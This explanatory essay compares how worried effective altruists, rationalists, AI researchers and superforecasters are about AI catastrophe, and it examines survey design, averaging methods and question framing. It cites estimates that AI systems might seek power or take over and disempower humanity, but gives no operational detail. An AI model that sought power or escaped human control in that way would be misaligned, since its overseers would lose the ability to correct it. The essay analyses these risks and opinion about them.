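# Are effective altruists and rationalists more worried about technological catastrophe than other people, and is the worry justified?

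## Who are the effective altruists and rationalists, and how did they come to study catastrophe?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The rationalist community is a looser network around the website LessWrong and several related blogs. Its members want to reason better, and they have argued about artificial intelligence (AI) since the site opened. The two communities share many people and an unusual preoccupation with the chance that new technology, above all AI, will kill everybody or permanently end human control of the future. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the White House attacked effective altruism over this preoccupation in the autumn of 2026.

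### Two beginnings

The rationalists' worry about AI is older than their community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to hasten the creation of machines smarter than people. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless its builders first learned how to give it goals compatible with human survival. From 2006 he wrote several hundred essays on probability, bias and clear thinking, partly because he thought people needed those skills before they could judge the argument about AI. The essays became the founding texts of the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009.

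Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction more than 600,000 words long. The New Republic, in a hostile 2026 account of both communities, calls it a common entry point. In the LessWrong community's own 2024 survey, 22% of respondents had found the site through the story, more than through any other source.

Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. The movement was distinctive for its readiness to compare causes that most donors consider separately. The New Republic illustrates this with its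 own rough figures. A programme that helps former prisoners into work might cost $10,000 a week, and the same money spent on malaria nets might save as many as eight lives. Many people find the comparison cold, but effective altruists think that more people die when donors refuse to make it.

### From malaria nets to extinction

The same habit of comparison, applied to the whole future, leads to an unusual concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), which is critical of the field that resulted, credits the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom with first trying to make the idea precise, in a 2002 paper. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020),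 which brought the subject to a wide readership and put a probability on each of the main dangers, defines it more briefly as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

The words about potential include futures in which nobody dies early. In 2013 Bostrom listed four kinds of existential catastrophe, one of which is never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest attainable level of productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, by this standard, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as one destroyed by nuclear war next year would have. They suspect that many people would not put the two in the same category, and that seems right.

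Why would someone who began with malaria nets put extinction first? The argument is a piece of arithmetic. The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. Among the figures that Cremer and Kemp collect, a low one, from Jason Matheny, is $10^{16}$ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose that a project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million. Then

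$$10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8},$$

or a hundred million lives in expectation, from a change in the odds too small for anyone to notice. Bostrom's figures for a future of space settlement and simulated minds run as high as $10^{58}$, and with numbers like those almost any reduction in risk beats almost any ordinary charity.

This reasoning supports longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the long run. Cremer and Kemp object that the founding approach to existential risk combines strong longtermism with two other minority positions. These are total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, and transhumanism, the view that there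 is value in humans becoming, or giving way to, enhanced or digital beings. They cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the broader group that includes utilitarians. They grant that other moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, but say that those reasons do not yet make a case for strong longtermism.

Plenty of members think that AI could kill people who are alive now, so their concern doesn't depend on the trillions who might be born later. Still, the two concerns tend to go together. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that respondents who agreed that the very long-term future matters most also tended to give AI risk a higher priority. Those who rated AI risk highly also wanted more of the movement's resources to go to "longtermist" causes, partly because the survey explicitly included global catastrophic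 risks in that option.

This arithmetic means that a longtermist can think an AI catastrophe is quite unlikely and still think that preventing it is the most important work in the world. So the high priority effective altruists give AI does not by itself show that they think disaster is likely.

People who want to compare probabilities usually ask about something easier to define than lost potential. The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. In informal discussion, people use p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. They disagree about what is comparable and often leave out the deadline, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect different things. The studies often compare worried people with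 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, although nobody has such a record on extinction.

Effective altruists came to prioritize AI gradually. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and declined to recommend it to donors. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by 2016 Karnofsky had made the risks of advanced AI a priority at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. The movement's members changed their priorities more slowly. Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the 2015 EA Survey. Pedersen and Moss report that AI's average rating has climbed steadily since it was added to the survey, and that by 2024 it matched the rating for global health and poverty.

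### How many people, and how much overlap

Both communities are small, and neither keeps a membership list. The most careful estimate for effective altruism is old and relies on the 2019 EA Survey, which 926 highly engaged people answered. A comparison with other records of involved people suggested that the survey had reached about 40% of the highly engaged, which implies a total of roughly 2,300. Adding the moderately engaged gave about 6,500 people worldwide, with a 90% range of 4,700 to 10,000. This larger number is less reliable because it depends on a guess about how many moderately engaged people ignored the survey.

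Since then the movement has grown, though it shrank for a time after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it, reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025 after moderate declines in the previous two years. Donors are a much larger group. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) counts around 86,000 people who gave through effective giving organisations in 2025, though some were probably counted more than once. Many of them may never have been to an EA meeting.

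No one has a good estimate of how many rationalists there are. The LessWrong questionnaire drew 3,083 answers in 2016 and 279 in 2024, but the volunteer who ran the later one put less effort into advertising it, so the fall is weak evidence about the community's size. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, has a far larger readership, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants. But reading a blog is a weak form of membership. Even among the LessWrong respondents, fewer than half said without qualification that they belonged to the LessWrong community.

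The two communities overlap heavily but not completely. In that questionnaire 26% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, 31% said "sorta", and 43% said no. LessWrong has also become a less common route into effective altruism. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism there. By 2024 the share was below 10%, and the most common routes were personal contacts and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement. Both groups are mostly male (the rationalists more so), mostly white and mostly in their twenties and thirties.

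The people who work on AI safety are another group. AI safety is technical and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue the goals their builders intend. Effective altruists and rationalists supplied many of the field's early workers and much of its early money. The field now has staff in AI companies, universities and government institutes, many of whom have no tie to either community. Most rationalists also do not work on AI. Of those who answered the LessWrong questionnaire, only 15% named AI as their field of work or study, and 47% said they did not belong to the AI alignment community even loosely. In 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately to compare their attitudes.

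Individuals can be hard to classify. Moore reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student, and AFP describes him as a key figure in the early days of effective altruism who now keeps his distance from the movement. A survey's apparent findings can change depending on whether it counts someone like him as an effective altruist, a domain expert or both.

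### What members disagree about

Effective altruists disagree about how much priority AI risk deserves. In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% of respondents called it a top priority, while 30% chose global health and poverty and 21% chose animal welfare; they could choose more than one. On average, they would give about 37% of the movement's resources to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. They split into two camps on longtermism, with few in the middle.

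Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged respondents would give 39% of resources to longtermist causes and 30% to people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 30% and 46%. The surveys probably reach the highly engaged more easily, so they may overstate how far the whole movement leans towards AI. But the highly engaged also run the movement's organisations.

Donations are a partial check on what people tell surveys. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health had for many years received much more money than AI. Moore's figures for 2025 support this for the movement as a whole. Of about $2 billion, roughly half went to global health and 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks of every kind, so AI's share must have been smaller than 30%. But half of the $2 billion came through one funder, Coefficient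 Giving, which gave about 50% to catastrophic risks and 35% to global health. The share going to catastrophic risks had also risen from about 20% in 2024. Global health led overall largely because GiveWell sent all of its $490 million there. These figures are rough, because Moore, who works for Giving What We Can, sorted the grants with help from an AI model, and some funders that are active in AI safety did not report.

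Rationalists differ at least as much among themselves. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, an informal analysis, reports how worried readers of Astral Codex Ten, a leading rationalist blog, were about existential risk from AI in early 2025. Seventeen per cent were extremely worried, 26% somewhat worried, 22% neutral, 22% not very worried, and 13% not worried at all.

### Three claims that people run together

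Critics who say that these communities are too worried may mean that members worry more than other people do. They may instead mean that the worry comes from something other than evidence, such as the kind of person who joins, the opinions of friends, or the source of a salary. Or they may mean that members overestimate the danger.

None of these settles the others. Volcanologists worry more than tourists about a hotel on the slope of a volcano, probably because they know more about volcanoes. Even if friendship and money have shaped members' opinions about AI, the danger could still be as great as they say. And a group that reasoned with perfect care could still overestimate a risk if its evidence was misleading.

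In 2026, a writer for Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, argued that the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism are a mixture of absurd ideas. He said it gave him pause to find so many of their adherents among the people most alarmed about AI, but added that none of this would show that AI is safe.

Evidence of bias matters to an outsider who has been relying on the communities' judgement. Suppose her own reading suggests a 2% chance of an AI disaster, but she has moved up to 10% because so many well-informed people say 20%. If she learns that most of them took the number from one another, she has a reason to move back towards 2%, but not below it. She should also ask how the people who are not worried formed their opinion, since their friends and employers may have influenced them too.

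## How can one measure whether a group worries more than others?

How much a person worries about a disaster doesn't always match how likely they think it is. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A New York Times podcast had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan replied that she had to be an optimist, then put the chance at about 15%. Karger himself said that much lower figures for extinction, 1% and 6%, seemed very big to him.

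Khan is more worried than Karger if we judge by her number, but not if we judge by her tone. Comparing whole groups raises the same problem.

### What to count as worry

Most studies use stated probabilities, which are easy to compare and to use in calculations. But many people have no probability in mind until somebody asks for one, and then they have little reason to think hard about it, because nobody could pay them for correctly predicting the end of the world. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month tournament in which specialists and superforecasters put probabilities on threats to humanity and argued about them. A small reward paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the team also rewarded them for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger had tested this method on 1,500 members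 of the public, using questions that would resolve soon. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people paid nothing. But the method pays people to move towards another group's opinion, which is a problem if we want to know how far apart the groups are.

Surveys can ask people to rank risks instead of estimating their probabilities. The EA Survey does something similar when it asks which causes deserve priority, though the answers also depend on where people think money can do some good. A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think each risk is. Two people could put AI, pandemics and nuclear war in the same order even if one of them thought all three were a hundred times likelier than the other did. This matters because people in the tournament who gave a high probability to one kind of catastrophe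 tended to give high probabilities to the others, perhaps because they thought the world was fragile in general.

One can also ask people how worried they feel, as the Astral Codex Ten survey did. This is probably closest to what critics mean when they call effective altruists anxious. But "somewhat worried" has no fixed meaning, and a nervous person may report more worry than a calm person who thinks the risk is equally likely.

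All these questions prompt people to think about the subject. To avoid that, a researcher can ask what worries people about AI and count how many bring up extinction unprompted. This shows what is already on people's minds, but not what they would say about the dangers they didn't mention.

Behaviour is harder to fake than what people say, but it can be difficult to interpret. Someone who leaves a good job to work on AI safety clearly takes the danger seriously, yet longtermist reasoning could justify the move even if she put the probability of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The new job may also bring a salary and friends. Donations raise the same difficulty. A person who saves nothing for old age may expect to be dead by then, may expect AI to make everybody rich, or may simply be too young to have started saving.

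Bets look like a better test until one tries to collect. The usual way round the problem is for the sceptic to pay now and for the worried person to pay back more later if everyone is still alive. Suppose both of them regard $100 today and $200 in ten years as equally good, provided the world survives. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance over those ten years should take the $100 so long as he will owe less than

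$$\frac{\$200}{1-0.2} = \$250.$$

At 5% the limit is about $211. The sceptic wants at least $200, which leaves little room for a deal, and he also has to trust the other person to pay in a decade. So if someone makes no such bet, that is only weak evidence that he doesn't believe his own estimate.

### Choices that create or hide a gap

If we measure worry by the probabilities people assign to catastrophe, we still have to decide whose probabilities to count. Rationalists are badly split over AI if every reader of Astral Codex Ten counts as one. Counting only people who work on AI safety would leave a group made up largely of people who took the job because they were worried.

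The comparison group needs the same scrutiny. To find experts for the tournament, Karger's team wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asked contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who was an expert in what. Karger calls the result a convenience sample in many ways. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they had declined because they thought the experts were wrong. Both absences would make the measured gap between experts and superforecasters smaller than the real one. Invitations sent through professional networks may well also reach effective altruists, who would then be counted among the experts they are meant to be compared with.

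How far apart two groups appear depends on which outcome they are asked about and whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The tournament's domain experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for extinction and only about twice theirs for catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger for catastrophe (11 points, against 5). A government deciding how much to spend will probably care more about the difference in points, while someone who wants to know how differently two groups see the world may prefer the ratio.

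The gap between groups also depends on the period the question covers. In a later project Karger brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the figures were 40% and 30%. Some of that convergence must come from the wider set of outcomes, but Karger thinks much of the disagreement was about when the danger would arrive.

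### One group, three averages

The measure of a group's worry also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is about 19%, mostly because of the person who answered 80%.

Forecasters sometimes use a third average, the geometric mean of odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 80% becomes 4 and 5% becomes about 0.053. One multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

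$$G = (0.001001 \times 0.0101 \times 0.0526 \times 0.1111 \times 4)^{1/5} \approx 0.047, \qquad \frac{G}{1+G} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The three averages react differently when one person changes his mind.

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| 80% becomes 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 19.2% | 1.2% |

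The mean hardly changes if a sceptic answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean is highly sensitive to that difference, and a single answer of zero makes it zero for the whole group. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the extreme answers are, so it is reasonable for describing a typical member but poor for detecting a small, very frightened minority.

The mean and median also differ in real surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered one of the questions on extinction gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Comparing one community's mean with another's median could therefore show a threefold gap between two groups with identical opinions.

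### How the question changes the answer

The probabilities people state can depend heavily on how they are asked. In a side experiment to the tournament, Karger's team recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for percentages. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. The team then gave the same people a list of reference probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

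It is unclear which answer people meant. The experiment changed both the odds format and the list of examples, so it can't show which of them changed the answers. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered a good deal. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may not have known how to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". Karger was unsure how to interpret the result.

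Examples sometimes raise estimates and make them more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his answer of about 1 in 50,000. But this is one person answering one question, and there are statistics on deaths from stings but none comparable for extinction.

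When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the team hadn't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute staff member guessed that the format had affected them less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That sounds right to me, but an effect smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If the odds format lowered the experts' figures by a factor of only a hundred, their 3% for AI would become 3 in 10,000.

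Wording also affects the answers of people who know a subject well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked a random half of the researchers for the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

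### The quarrel over AI Impacts' surveys

Journalists quote the extinction figures from AI Impacts' 2023 survey more than any others. Katja Grace and her co-authors wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

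Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had taken money from funders tied to effective altruism, so one of the groups we are comparing may have paid for the survey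 of the other.

Grace replies at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and her case about who answered is good. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the final page, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety researchers were roughly a tenth of respondents at most. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was still 5%. Dietterich's refusal shows that some sceptics did stay away, but campaigners can't have produced that median. As for the funders, AI Impacts spent much of the money on paying respondents $50 each to raise the response rate, which someone who wanted a biased sample would be unlikely to do.

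Her answer to the complaint about wording is weaker. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, which asked about AI advances in general, AI advances within the next 100 years, or human inability to control AI systems. The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. But the 10% was for losing control, which is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered each version, and many people round to 5 or 10, so one shouldn't read much into the discrepancy, but it fits van Erven's suspicion that respondents had no definite scenario in mind.

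All three versions also mention extinction, so comparing them can't show how the mention itself affects answers. People who had thought little about the subject are a problem for AI Impacts, whose survey illustrated "very little" thought with the words "I can't remember thinking about this." If they give the same 5% as everyone else, then 5% may be the sort of number people produce when a stranger asks about an alarming possibility. Grace answers that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. This makes it unlikely that most respondents think the risk is tiny, but it doesn't show that they had a settled opinion before the survey.

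She also concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction rather than disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction.

Effective altruists and rationalists have often discussed their p(doom) before they take a survey, so suggestive wording may raise their answers less than it raises those of people without a settled view. If so, the survey understates the gap between these communities and other researchers, which is the opposite of what the critics suppose.

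### Asking without mentioning extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London tried to avoid suggesting answers to the people they surveyed. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI-related preprints to take part, and analysed 4,260 replies. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", had an empty box for the answer. The team sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

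Existential risk came to 3.4%. Malicious use was highest at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on speculative, long-term risks.

This survey is evidence against the idea that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But the 3.4% is a narrow count, because alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, and some of the alignment answers were only about handing important decisions to AI without knowing whether it serves our interests. More importantly, each person could name only one chief worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks widespread misinformation is certain might sensibly write "misinformation". She would count as concerned in AI Impacts' survey and unconcerned in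 this one, even though her answers were consistent.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts puts its own response rate at 15% and the London team's at 4%, while the London team (O'Donovan and colleagues) reports 7.6%. The London figures differ because 7.6% of those invited (7,595 people) started the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4.3% (4,260 people). The team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. It also surveyed a broader group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so the two surveys' results would differ somewhat even if they had used the same questions.

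Other answers in the London survey show that who is "more worried" can depend on the measure. 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a government survey. But when both groups picked harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

### What a good comparison would need

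*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard study that quotes AI Impacts' two averages, shows why it is hard to compare groups across surveys. Before a public event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to come, the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", people picked from bands instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The study lists these differences, but we can't tell how much of the gap each one explains.

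A good comparison would ask randomly chosen members and non-members the same question at the same time. Neither community has a membership list, so the practical approach is to survey a group that can be listed, such as authors at AI conferences, and ask everyone at the end whether they consider themselves effective altruists or rationalists. AI Impacts had to guess the number of safety researchers from a question about interests, and the London team compared people by gender, employer and attitudes, but not by membership. Adding that question would have let either team compare members with colleagues in the same line of work.

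The organisers should ask the open question about worries before they mention extinction. Respondents could then give separate probabilities for extinction and for disempowerment by the same date, with a random half answering in percentages and the other half in odds. The organisers should publish every answer so that readers can calculate whichever average they prefer.

Such a survey would have to be big. If 3% of 4,000 AI researchers belonged to either community, it would include 120 members, with only 60 for each answer format. A survey of AI researchers would also miss the many members who don't work on AI. Both communities are so small that a random sample of the public would include too few of those members, so researchers would have to rely on volunteers and compare them with outsiders of similar age, sex and education.

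## Do they give higher probabilities than AI researchers and forecasters?

Existing surveys fall well short of that design, but they allow a rough answer. The people who lead the two communities' work on existential risk give higher probabilities of disaster than the typical AI researcher, and much higher ones than the typical superforecaster. The size of the gap depends on what counts as a disaster. There is less evidence about ordinary members, who are probably less worried than their leaders.

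### The people who lead the field

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small invitation-only meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026 the organisers asked that year's guests for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

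These probabilities include futures in which people survive. One guest put extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger lay in permanent disempowerment, which he said might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment as long as humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time now.

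Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has guessed how often an AI takeover would end in extinction, and his answer is about a quarter of the time. If we apply that to the Summit's median, we get

$$0.25 \times 0.25 \approx 6\%$$

for extinction. The conversion is crude. The 25% also covers extinction without any takeover and permanent rule by a small group of people, and Greenblatt had in mind the three centuries after a takeover, not the years before 2100. But it gives some idea of how much of a high p(doom) can come from outcomes other than death.

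The survey results also depend on who was invited. One researcher complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central figures who held those ideas, and then presented their survey answers as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded that the event selected for these views, but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many guests had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The complaint about the memos was in any case mostly about which risks deserve more money.

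It is less obvious which way the invitations biased the 25% median. Another critic thought the guest list might have neglected several groups. These included academic machine-learning researchers, who would probably have lowered the median, but also campaigners for a pause in AI development and people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, who would almost certainly have raised it. The clearer bias comes from the subject of the meeting, which attracts people who are already worried.

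For the same reason, 25% is a poor guess at what an ordinary effective altruist or rationalist believes. About a third of the Astral Codex Ten readers surveyed in 2025 were not very worried about AI or not worried at all. They didn't give probabilities, but their median would probably be far below 25%.

Estimates like the Summit's date back to at least 2021, when Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was roughly 30%, and it was roughly 20% when he asked about the same loss resulting from too little technical safety research. He set no deadline and asked about lost value instead of deaths, so a longtermist could answer 30% while expecting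 most people alive today to be fine.

Some well-known estimates from inside effective altruism are lower. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results of the 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared them with several older estimates. Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, had multiplied the probabilities of several steps to get 5% by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that the necessary systems would become feasible, 80% that there would be strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 65% that some systems would seek power in damaging ways. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of serious damage. Including the chances that humanity would permanently lose control and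 that this would count as a catastrophe lowers the figure to 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's answer two years later.

### AI researchers

The newest large survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth edition of a survey whose wording has caused much argument. Participants answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

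The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier.

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points, probably because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%. When slightly fewer than half of respondents say 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and a few more such answers can raise it to 10%. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the share giving at least 10% was 47% on the general question, 51% on the one about losing control, and 41% on the one limited to the next 100 years. Weighting these by the number of answers gives between 46% and 47%. In 2024 the corresponding share was 51%, so a shift of four or five people in every hundred was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

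In the 2024 results, 26% of researchers across all three versions of the question gave a probability of at least 25%, so about one in four was at least as pessimistic as the Summit's median guest. At least three-quarters of the guests gave a higher probability than the median researcher. The guests' question covered every cause of disaster, which should raise their figure, but stopped at 2100, which should lower it, whereas the researchers' general question covered only AI and had no deadline. Most people who expect AI to end human control expect it this century, so neither correction is likely to be large.

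The researchers look calmer in their answers to another question. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 the median for the extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example, was 5% and the mean was 9%. That mean is little more than half of the 16.2% from the direct question on extinction, and about a quarter of the Summit's 34%. It had also fallen from 14% in 2022, during a year in which ChatGPT came out and public alarm about AI grew. The drop counts against the claim that researchers are becoming steadily more worried. One possible explanation is that the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

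AI Impacts thinks these surveys probably underrepresent people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at academic venues. Some of those people are very worried. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. But the interviews don't show how common such worry is among insiders, because Palisade Research, which made the series, found its subjects through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

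A high probability of catastrophe doesn't mean the same thing to many AI researchers as it does to people who have reorganised their careers around the risk. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34% said faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would. About 72% wanted more research on AI safety. A researcher can evidently think that her field has a one-in-ten chance of ending human control and still want it to speed up. Some of these researchers may believe that AI will prevent other disasters or bring benefits worth the gamble, but the 10% may also have little connection to their other beliefs.

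The December 2024 answers are old for this subject, but a more recent poll is much smaller and used a vaguer question. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% said it wasn't plausible at all. "Plausible" could mean 2% or 60%, so we can infer that few of the 103 dismiss the idea, but we can't infer much about how their probabilities compare with anyone else's.

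### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger's team ran from June to October 2022, gives the best comparison with skilled forecasters because both sides answered the same questions under the same rules. Hadshar divides the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, so she probably swapped the two numbers.

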